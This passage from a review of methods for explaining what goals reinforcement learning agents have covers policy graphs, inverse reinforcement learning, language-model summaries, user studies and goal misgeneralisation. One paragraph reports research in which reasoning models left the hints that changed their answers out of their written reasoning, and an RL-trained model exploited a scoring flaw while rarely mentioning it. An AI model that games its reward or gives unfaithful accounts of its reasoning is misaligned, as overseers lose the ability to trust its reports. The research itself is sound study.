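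Comparing the action with one the cook didn't take would make more sense, but the graph has no data on actions the cook never took. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that policy graphs can't properly answer "why not?" questions, which require a causal model of the kitchen as well as counts.

### Interpretability against reliability

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability, the share of time in which the agent has at least one ascribed intention, and reliability, the probability that the agent fulfils an ascribed intention. A higher threshold for ascribing intentions makes them more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

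The best result came from a kitchen divided by a counter. With a threshold of 0.5, one trained agent was ascribed an intention 77% of the time and had a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In a cramped kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving soup were ascribed an intention only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

An agent that picked its actions at random was ascribed an intention less than 0.1% of the time, but in those states it also scored high on reliability, because almost any series of moves from them fulfills a desire. Reliability averages only values above the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it can't fall below 0.5 for any agent. A high reliability score therefore means little unless interpretability is also high.

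Both figures are calculated from the graph rather than from testing the predictions on new games, so they are only as accurate as the graph. The calculation assumes that a state's description contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose an empty-handed cook always walks to whichever pot it didn't use last. If the description omits which pot that was, the graph gives each pot a probability of 0.5, although the true probability is always 0 or 1.

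An auditor can check the graph by building a copy of the agent that picks its actions at the recorded frequencies. The copy of the agent with the 77% result lost only about 20 of the original's 395 points. A copy of a different agent in the same kitchen lost all of the original's 108 points when it used the same simple description, and none when the description also included the partner's position. The auditor would need access to the kitchen to run this check.

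The graph is probably most useful for finding moments that need a closer look. In one game, an agent had no ascribed intention between steps 200 and 280, when both pots were full of soup and its partner wasn't passing it a dish. Later, the agent stood by the serving point holding soup and failed to serve it. It kept turning and trying to interact with an onion left on the counter, a situation it had never been in before. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep the counter clear at all costs. This is plausible, but they would need to change the scene and run the agent again to find out.

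### Likely outcomes and wanted outcomes

Like a belief map, a policy graph doesn't distinguish the outcomes an agent aims for from those that are merely likely. Every taxi trip uses fuel, so if an observer lists "use fuel" as a desire, that intention gets a value of 1. So does "drive into the wall" if someone watching the stuck taxi lists it as a desire.

A related problem, which Montese (2026) identifies in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, is that the value mixes how strongly the agent's choices favour an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. Suppose two cooks both have a 0.3 chance of serving soup. The first has an unhelpful partner, so no cook in its place could do better. The second could reach 0.95 but usually wanders off. The graph gives both cooks the same value, although only the first is doing everything it can to serve soup.

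Montese's remedy is the potential intention, the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. It would be 0.3 for the first cook and 0.95 for the second. This separates a lack of effort from a lack of opportunity, but it doesn't solve the problem of fuel. The highest possible value for using fuel is 1 and the taxi reaches it, so the taxi looks fully committed to using fuel. An observer would also need the lowest value the taxi could reach, which is also 1 as long as it has to drive. Knowing the lowest value still doesn't help with the wall, because the stuck taxi could avoid it but doesn't.

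Montese also wants to explain how agents choose among several intentions. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the method to self-driving cars. The observer lists desires such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross, and can also use the graph to detect misconduct, such as ignoring stop signs. In Montese's newer example, a car about to change lanes brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The existing method would explain that the car stopped to avoid a collision. Montese wants the explanation to add that the car had intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, and prioritized safety once it couldn't do both.

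The plan is to learn the agent's priorities from its choices, then map whether pursuing one intention helps, hinders or does not affect another. Separating effort from opportunity matters because a car that abandons a lane change may have given it a low priority or may have had no room. This work in progress has no results yet.

### Who supplies the desires?

The program can only ascribe desires that the observer has listed. In the divided kitchen, one agent couldn't reach the pots or the serving point, so it never fulfilled any of the three listed desires, and the program ascribed no intentions to it. The agent was passing onions and dishes over the counter, which wasn't on the list. The program also ascribed no intentions to a second agent, in another kitchen, whose training had failed and whose behaviour was random, so the result doesn't distinguish random behaviour from behaviour the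 observer hasn't listed.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that the list has to come from a person, because statistics alone don't show which decisions matter. Their example is an agent at a traffic light that is green only 5% of the time. The agent earns a reward for going on green. On yellow it always turns left, and on red it picks at random among the three directions other than ahead. Suppose an analyst has to merge two colours to simplify the graph. Merging green with yellow makes the agent's next action more predictable overall than merging yellow with red, but it hides the only decision that earns a reward.

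A person who writes the list will understand the explanations, but will include only purposes that already seemed likely to them. If the list contains "deliver the passenger" but not "end the trip", the graph will show that the first fits, and nobody will notice that the second fits equally well. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, concedes that some agents may have no explicit intentions at all, but defends ascribing intentions to them when doing so is useful and reliable.

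### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An observer could try to avoid choosing a list by calculating the agent's reward function from its behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell set out the main difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose an agent at a fork always goes left, and the episode then ends. Here are two rewards that would explain it:

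| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| There is a coin on the left | 1 | 0 |
| There is a trap on the right | 0 | −1 |

The first agent seeks something and the second avoids something, but they behave identically. A reward of 0 for both directions also fits this behavior, because every choice is then optimal.

Ng and Russell describe all the solutions for tasks in which the reward depends only on the state. Let R list the reward in each state. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a contains the probabilities if the agent takes action a instead. The policy is optimal if, for every action a, all the entries of this list are at least 0:

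(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

The last two factors give the value of each state under the policy, so the condition requires that no other action leads to better states on average. If two reward functions satisfy it, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. To pick one, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the observed action beat the next best by a wide margin, and rewards that are small or zero in most states. These preferences are sensible tie-breakers, but they aren't evidence about the agent.

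Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for the end of the episode, and change the reward as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The Q-value of every action in state s then falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The coin and the trap are an example, with Φ = 1 at the fork. An observer who knows exactly how often the agent makes each choice, and how those frequencies depend on its Q-values, still can't tell the two cases apart.

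Chance can also make an agent's reward ambiguous. Suppose a robot slips half the time when it crosses a patch of ice. It might earn 2 for getting across and 0 for slipping, or the reverse. Both average 1, so the robot has the same reason to cross. If salt is then put on the ice so that the robot never slips, crossing earns 2 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward in the same environment, but that reward can lead to the wrong behaviour once the environment changes. This seriously limits explanations that have to hold in new circumstances.

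Extra evidence can narrow the choice. At the fork, an experimenter could open a middle path with a known reward of 0.5. An agent trained with the coin would still learn to go left, while one trained with the trap would learn to take the middle path. If the company shared the reward code, an observer could see what the agent was trained on.

Neither kind of evidence is quite as good for a finished policy. An agent that has never seen a middle path may ignore it under either reward, just as the taxi ignores the open road around the new wall. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, or that its mistakes follow a known pattern. An analyst who applied it to the stuck taxi would get a reward function that makes staying below the wall worthwhile. This function would fit the taxi's behaviour perfectly but be wrong about both the training reward and the futures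 on which the taxi's values are based.

### Reasons borrowed from people

A language model can explain observed behaviour much more naturally than a table of probabilities can, but the reason it gives may have nothing to do with the agent. The clearest case is *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2018), which produced such reasons on purpose. People said what they were thinking as they made each move in Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. A neural network then learned to translate a state and an action into the kind of thing a person would say in that situation. When an agent played the game, the network supplied a reason for each of its moves.

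In a user study, people found these rationalisations more satisfying than a plain announcement of the action or a display of the agent's numbers. Ehsan and colleagues define rationalisation as explaining the behaviour as if a human had done it, and they don't claim that the reasons reveal how the agent decides.

The network receives the agent's move but no information about why the agent made it. It would give the same explanation for a frog that hops forward because it has learned to cross the road and for one that always hops forward. Replacing the policy would not change the explanation unless it also changed the next move.

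### Language models that call explanation tools

TalkToAgent, the system for questions about water tanks, bases each answer on the output of a program that examines or simulates the trained agent, for example by reward decomposition. It uses five copies of a language model. One chooses the program, one writes any code it needs, one checks that code, one helps to correct errors, and one explains the output.

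Kim and colleagues tested how often language models chose the right tool on 90 questions, repeated ten times. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time with a few worked examples in its instructions and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tested scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most of the errors involved ambiguous requests, such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. GPT-4.1 also passed the right settings to the tool every time.

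Writing new control programs was harder. Kim and colleagues allowed the system up to ten attempts at each of ten requested policies and repeated the test seven times. The system failed far less often when it had a second model to help correct errors. Without that model, it often repeated the same mistake until it ran out of attempts.

These figures show that the system usually runs the right analysis. Kim and colleagues judged the written explanations only by discussing examples, so they report no error rate for the part that people read. The explaining model also receives a description of the tanks and instructions to relate the results to how they work. A capable model could write a convincing paragraph about pumps and water levels from that description alone. An experimenter could test for this by giving the model a chart from a different agent and checking whether the explanation changes.

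### Summaries of a whole policy

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe an agent's general strategy. Its system, SySLLM, first converts each step the agent takes into text, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", followed by the agent's action. For small grid tasks, it collects 50 episodes. GPT-4-turbo then writes several summaries, and the system picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

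To check SySLLM's summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent and write their own. They then compared the two sets point by point, giving half a mark for a partial match. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84.0% of the experts' points, and the experts supported 83.9% of SySLLM's points. That support fell to 76.9% for an agent that dodges moving obstacles. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

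That claim attributes a mental activity to the agent, and others that survived are similar. In one summary, an agent avoids lava, "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". An expert watching a video can confirm that the agent avoids lava but not that it is aware of anything. The scores therefore measure agreement about behaviour, and two minutes of video is a weak standard even for that, because some of the unsupported points could be true of episodes the experts didn't see.

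The instructions also state the agent's task, so the language model doesn't have to infer the goal. The model does take the agent's behaviour into account to some extent, because it described a randomly acting agent as having no clear strategy. A harder test would be to use an agent that has learned to pursue the wrong goal competently.

In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to video highlights. But they were not significantly better at matching one kind of summary to the right agent than the other. For one of the three agents, people who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate. *SySLLM*, an earlier version of the paper (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), quotes a participant who liked being told what went on "behind the scenes" and believed the text had revealed code the agent was using, such as a rule to turn right at walls.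 The language model had no access to the agent's code and had inferred the pattern from descriptions of the agent's moves.

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) apply a more demanding test by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict the agent's actual decisions. They train a language model to write explanations and report that these lead to more accurate predictions than explanations from several other training methods. The test rules out explanations that fit any behaviour equally well, but not a false reason that happens to predict the right action. "It wants to reach the door" might be such a reason for the maze agent that trained with red doors.

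### When the agent is itself a language model

Some agents trained by reinforcement learning are language models that state their own reasons, and these can be just as incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning left out the hint 75% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 61% of the time. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning in six environments where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for current ones. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*,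 measures the problem without planting hints, by comparing the parts of the input that influence a model's decision with those that influence its explanation. How well the two match has little to do with the model's accuracy, but further training improved the match without making the models worse at their tasks.

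## Do people learn the agent's goal from these explanations?

An explanation can describe an agent accurately and still give people the wrong idea of its goal. Researchers test what people learn by showing them explanations, asking them questions about the agent and marking their answers. The main studies differ in what they count as a correct answer. Some use the reward that trained the agent, some use its Q-values or its next action, and one uses the researchers' own account of how the agent works.

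### Describing an agent and predicting its next move

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four objects on a map each turn. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

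For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which attack the agent would choose and then saw its choice. A control group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the game. A third group instead saw reward bars, which show how much of each of six kinds of reward the agent expects from each possible attack. The fourth group saw both saliency maps and reward bars.

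At the end, participants wrote down how they thought the agent makes its decisions. The researchers graded these descriptions against their own list of points. Four basic points, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, were worth 25% each, and subtler observations earned a little extra.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also found a significant difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). But that comparison counts the group that saw both explanations among those who saw reward bars, so it doesn't show that the bars are enough by themselves. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086).

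Some of the credited points are also easy to pick up from the explanation's label. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars, which the tutorial described as the AI's prediction of its future score. Their answer would fit any agent trained on the same reward.

The predictions of the next move gave a less encouraging result. Participants didn't get better at them over the 14 decisions, and the effect of the explanations depended on the situation:

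- For four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so people hardly needed an explanation.
- For three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. People in the control group could use a simple rule, such as attacking the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to take everything into account.
- When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In one of these cases, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong.
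- When the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend, 77% of participants were wrong.

These effects cancelled out when averaged over all the decisions, so the group that described the agent best was not reliably better at predicting it. Its members also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### The agent that feared harming its friends

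Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy losses from harming its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. This was odd because the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues call these predictions the agent's paranoia.

They traced it to the learning rule, a decomposed version of SARSA, whose values reflect the random actions taken in training. Many of the agent's actions were random early on, and one in ten still were at the end. Some of these random actions hit friends, and the values still included the expected losses after the random actions stopped.

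A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every map contains three friends and one enemy, and attacking a friend costs 100 points. If one action in ten is random, three quarters of those random actions hit a friend, so the agent loses an average of 7.5 points per turn. With the study's discount factor of 0.9 and a game that never ends, the expected future loss is

7.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 67.5

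The bar for harming friends would show −67.5 for an attack on the enemy, although the finished agent would never harm a friend. The same learning rule produced almost exact values in Cliffworld, so the problem doesn't appear in every task.

The eight participants had learned something true about the agent's values, though it would have been wrong as a forecast. A test based only on behaviour would have given them no credit for it. But the bars didn't show them what caused the agent's apparent fear. One participant guessed that the agent was afraid of meeting a map full of friendly forts, when the cause was its own random behaviour in training.

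It is also unclear how much the fear affected the agent's choices. In the simplified example, it lowers the value of every attack on an enemy by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the attacks rank. The fear would matter if some attacks were likely to get the agent killed sooner, because the agent would then have fewer turns in which to harm friends. The participant with the highest score gave this kind of explanation, writing that the agent sought out damage for the sake of its allies. Anderson and colleagues didn't test whether the agent would choose differently with the fear removed from its values.

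### Ranking an agent's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether people can identify an agent's goal. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent. In one study, 127 people judged four simulated cars on a highway, and in the other, 159 people judged three Pac-Man agents.

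Some participants watched short videos of the agent, while others saw still images with reward bars. The moments shown were either sampled at random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks situations where the choice of action matters most.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies, including when the moments were sampled randomly (p = 0.014 for the highway, p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). Choosing important moments helped people who watched videos of Pac-Man (p = 0.002), but not those who watched videos of the highway. Combining important moments with reward bars was not significantly better overall than using reward bars alone.

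In the highway task, the training rewards determined the correct answers. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so "speeding up" was correct. On this hard comparison, 55% of participants answered correctly with reward bars and important moments, 44% with reward bars and random moments, and 18% to 26% with videos.

In Pac-Man, the rewards don't directly show what an agent prioritises. A normal pill earns 1 point, a power pill earns 5 and a blue ghost earns at least 20. But the maze contains so many normal pills that an agent trained on these rewards concentrates on them. Septon and colleagues therefore determined the right answers by observing each agent's actions and Q-values over several games.

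This makes the Pac-Man result harder to interpret, because the reward bars showed the same kind of Q-values that helped determine the right answers. Someone could do well by reading the tallest bar without learning anything else about the agent. The bars also showed only the action the agent chose, so the tallest one may have had little influence on the choice, as with the taxi's fare.

The agents in both studies used HRA, whose component values can include rewards that the agent will never collect. The correct answers in the highway study don't depend on those values, but in the Pac-Man study, errors in them could affect both the explanation and the correct answer.

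One Pac-Man agent shows that the right answer can be unclear. Its training gave blue ghosts a weight 100 times that of normal pills, but its Q-values for the two were nearly equal. Participants were marked correct if they said that it preferred ghosts. At most 31% of any group did, slightly less than the third expected from guessing among three answers. A participant who saw two similar bars and answered "indifferent" would have read the explanation correctly but been marked wrong.

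### Pictures of what would change the agent's mind

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) also used Pac-Man agents with different rewards, but explained them with altered pictures of the game. Each picture is supposed to show a small change that would make the agent choose a different action. For example, if removing a ghost would make the agent take the shortest path to a pill, the agent was probably avoiding the ghost.

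The 81 participants had to name the object, such as ghosts or power pills, that each of three agents' rewards made most important. People who saw no altered pictures averaged 0.80 correct answers out of 3, and those who saw altered pictures from the new method averaged 1.65, a significant improvement. Those who saw pictures from an older method averaged 1.18.

When Huber and colleagues fed the altered pictures back to the agents, those made with the new method produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, and those made with the older method 20% to 28%. People who saw mostly incorrect pictures still did better on average than people who saw none. The pictures may have drawn attention to relevant objects even when they were wrong about the agent. A good score on this kind of test doesn't prove that the explanation was accurate.

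The better scores also had limited practical value. When participants chose which agent they would want to play for them, either to earn points or to survive, neither kind of picture helped them choose better. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowing which strategies work well in the game.

### When a comparison makes things harder

People often explain a choice by contrasting it with something familiar, which can make the explanation shorter. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this idea on whole policies in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in the lower half, down in the upper half, and stays put if something blocks her way. Participants then predicted the move of another character, Bob, at a marked position.

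A complete explanation was a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions whose branches end in actions. A contrastive one was also a decision tree, but some branches ended in "same as Alice". The small trees had four or five endings and the large ones had nine or ten.

Narayanan and colleagues analyzed data from 51 people, after excluding 36 who had failed the practice questions. Most predictions were correct with either kind of explanation, and the differences in accuracy weren't significant, so the main measure was how long people took.

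| Size of the explanations | Faster to use | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete | Complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both large | Complete | No significant difference |

Contrastive explanations never did significantly better than complete ones. At best, they did about as well when they were much shorter than the complete ones. 98% of people passed a memory check on Alice's rule, but applying it may have taken extra effort. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations might do better if the complete ones were much larger than those tested.

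These results don't settle whether people benefit from an answer to "why this action rather than that one?", because the explanations compared whole policies and gave no reasons. They also don't show whether people can learn an agent's goal, because Bob had none. He followed rules that a program had generated at random, not a trained policy, so participants could predict his moves correctly without learning a goal.

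Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied answers to questions about single actions. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store their goals explicitly. In a survey with 104 analysed responses, people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They received a full explanation of each action, a contrastive one or none.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings (out of 5) of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received a full one.

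A contrastive explanation can also address the wrong question. In one scenario, it gave the robot's reason for flipping a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but omitted that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. Winikoff surveyed only people's opinions, although the agents had explicit goals that could have been used to test understanding.

### Which goal did Ms. Pac-Man learn?

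Towers and colleagues tested whether people could name an agent's goal. They trained four agents on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill or blue ghost.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

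Each of the 100 participants saw a situation from the game and an explanation of an agent's decision, then chose one of the four goals. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and could expect to get 25% right by guessing.

| Explanation | What it contains | Correct goals | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | Video of the agent acting in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
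| Reward forecast | Written summary and chart of the reward expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence that states the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | Image highlighting what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video worked best and was the only explanation that beat guessing for all four goals. But participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunts energy pills and ghosts slightly more often than they recognised it. The two goals sometimes lead to similar behaviour, and a short clip may not show the difference. The study had no control group that only watched the agent play, so it is unclear how much a clip from a similar past situation adds to ordinary observation.

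The agent that tries to lose a life is especially useful for testing explanations because its goal makes no sense to a human player. People can often guess a sensible goal from what they know about the game, so someone looking for a fault needs an explanation that can correct such guesses.

Participants who read the reward forecast recognised the life-losing agent 50.5% of the time, but were right about 30% of the time across the other three goals. The life-losing agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. This clue would have disappeared if Towers and colleagues had given the agent a positive reward for each lost life.

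People who saw saliency maps most often answered that the life-losing agent wanted to eat dots. That was wrong, and so was the most common answer for each of the other three agents. A map that highlights a ghost doesn't show whether the agent is running away from the ghost or towards it, so people have to guess the agent's goal.

Similarly, participants who read descriptions of the next action chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, although it was correct for only 100. This helps explain why they identified the surviving agent's goal 46.5% of the time but the other agents' goals only about 23% of the time. Even with the video, more than half the answers about the life-losing agent gave it a more sensible goal.

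### Feeling sure and being right

Towers and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer. With the video, confidence was a reasonable guide. People who felt unconfident were right 31% of the time, and those who felt very confident were right 60% of the time. (A few people felt very unconfident and were mostly right, but they gave only five answers.)

With the other explanations, participants were often wrong even when they were confident. After reading the agent's next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and about 28% of those answers were correct. Of the very confident answers, 21% were correct. With saliency maps, participants were confident in 188 answers, and 24% of those were correct.

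People rated sentences such as "the agent will move left" almost as highly as the video, perhaps because they are easy to understand. But such a sentence doesn't explain why the agent moves left. People gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings for understanding and ease of use, even though it led to the second-best answers.

Other studies found similar gaps. In the highway study by Septon and colleagues, reward bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction ratings were 4.93 out of 7 for videos of random moments and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three groups. People who watched videos of important moments were about as satisfied as people who saw reward bars, despite doing worse on the test.

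In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, people who watched clips without an explanation had the lowest accuracy but the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people who saw no altered pictures were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older method's pictures.

The same problem occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. If explanations also raise people's confidence when the AI is wrong, people may become less likely to notice the mistake.

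### Different tests of understanding

| Study | What participants did | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Predicted attacks and described the agent | The agent's actions and the researchers' list of points |
| Septon and colleagues | Ranked pairs of rewards | Training rewards for the cars, Q-values and actions for Pac-Man |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Predicted a move | The rules that generated the policy |
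| Towers and colleagues | Chose one of four goals | The reward used in training |
| Winikoff | Rated trust and their own understanding | None |

People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Someone can predict Bob's moves without knowing of any goal, or know that the strategy game agent's goal is a high score without being able to predict its next attack. Ranking rewards requires more detailed knowledge than naming a goal. Two taxis may both have the goal of delivering a passenger but take different routes because one loses more points for driving through mud.

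In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) found some evidence that this detail helps people predict what a robot will do. In the study, 39 people watched robots in small grid worlds and then predicted their routes in new ones. How participants practised made no significant difference. But those who mostly reasoned about rewards and costs generally predicted better than those who mostly restated the task, such as reaching the destination. This comparison is tentative because only four people were in the second group. People who are better at the task may also be more likely to reason about rewards and costs.

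Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend testing what people can do with an explanation instead of relying on their opinions of it. They note that it is easy to test whether people can predict the agent's next action, but this may reveal little about their understanding of a plan that takes hundreds of steps. Asking people to name the agent's goal covers the whole plan, but researchers have to train several agents with different rewards. Asking them to predict the next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge, would fall between the two, but there is no agreed way to decide what an agent's sub-goal is.

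The tests also don't work for explanations that contain the answer. If a program says "the cook intends to serve soup", people asked to name the cook's intention could repeat that, whether or not it was true. Explanations that state a goal outright therefore need a different test, such as asking people to predict what the agent will do next.

Recent studies still use several kinds of measure. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy, then rate how much they trust agents they see in clips. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a more practical test, in which a robot arm carries a mug. Participants know what the robot should do, including keeping the mug upright and away from a laptop, and they demonstrate the task to correct the robot's learned reward. The researchers train a new reward function on these demonstrations and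 measure how well the resulting movements meet the true objectives. This tests whether an explanation helps people notice and correct a gap in the robot's goal.

None of the four main studies tested people on an agent that had learned to competently pursue a different goal from the one its designer intended. The life-losing agent had a strange goal, but its designers chose that goal and included it in the list of answers. If the maze agent that learned from red doors had been in such a study, "reach the door" would have counted as correct even if the agent was seeking red things instead.

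The four studies also didn't ask people to predict what a trained agent would do in situations unlike its training. An experimenter could show some participants an explanation of the maze agent and others an explanation made for a different agent, then ask both groups where the maze agent will go in a maze with a blue door and a red box. If both groups predicted equally well, those who saw the real explanation would have learned nothing specific about the maze agent from it.

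## Do the ascribed goals match what the policy learned?

The maze agent that learned from red doors is imaginary, but real agents have gone wrong in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave agents a correct reward but trained them in environments where something else nearly always accompanied the reward. When they separated the two, the agents were as skilful as before but often pursued the wrong one. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

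### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the episode, and there are no other rewards or penalties. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

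The success rate alone would not have shown this. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because a moved coin often lies on the way to the end. The small difference could simply mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the agent might seem to have had the coin as its goal and usually reached it.

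Nobody tested explanations of this agent, but the results show roughly what different methods would have produced:

| Source of the explanation | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | It is running right to get the coin | It is running right to get the coin |
| Agent's value estimates | It expects a high reward at the end | It expects a high reward at the end |
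| Simulation of the policy | It will reach the end and get the coin | It will reach the end, and get the coin only if it is on the way |

The reward-based explanation is accurate until the coin moves. After that it is false, but its wording doesn't change. Reward decomposition wouldn't help, because the coin is the only source of reward, so the chart would have a single bar labelled "coin". A belief map would include both the coin and the end of the level, since every successful training run reached them together.

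The agent's value estimates come from a critic, a network separate from the actor that chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A bar labelled "coin" would therefore have shown the value the critic assigned to the end of the level.

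They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran on through. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. An explanation based on the critic would be wrong about where this agent was going, even if it described the critic perfectly. This can't happen when an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, because the Q-values then determine both the explanation and the action.

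### Other wrong goals

In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and its cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region near the corner during training didn't fully fix this. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

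A third agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. "It is collecting keys to open the chests" would have been a reasonable explanation in training, but the agent pursued keys even when it no longer needed them to open chests.

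More varied training can prevent these mistakes. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that selecting training levels in which the agent falls far short of the best possible result can also help. This method tends to find levels where a substitute goal no longer works, which are also the kind needed to check a goal explanation.

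### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Which substitute goal an agent adopts seems to depend on the details of the setup. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

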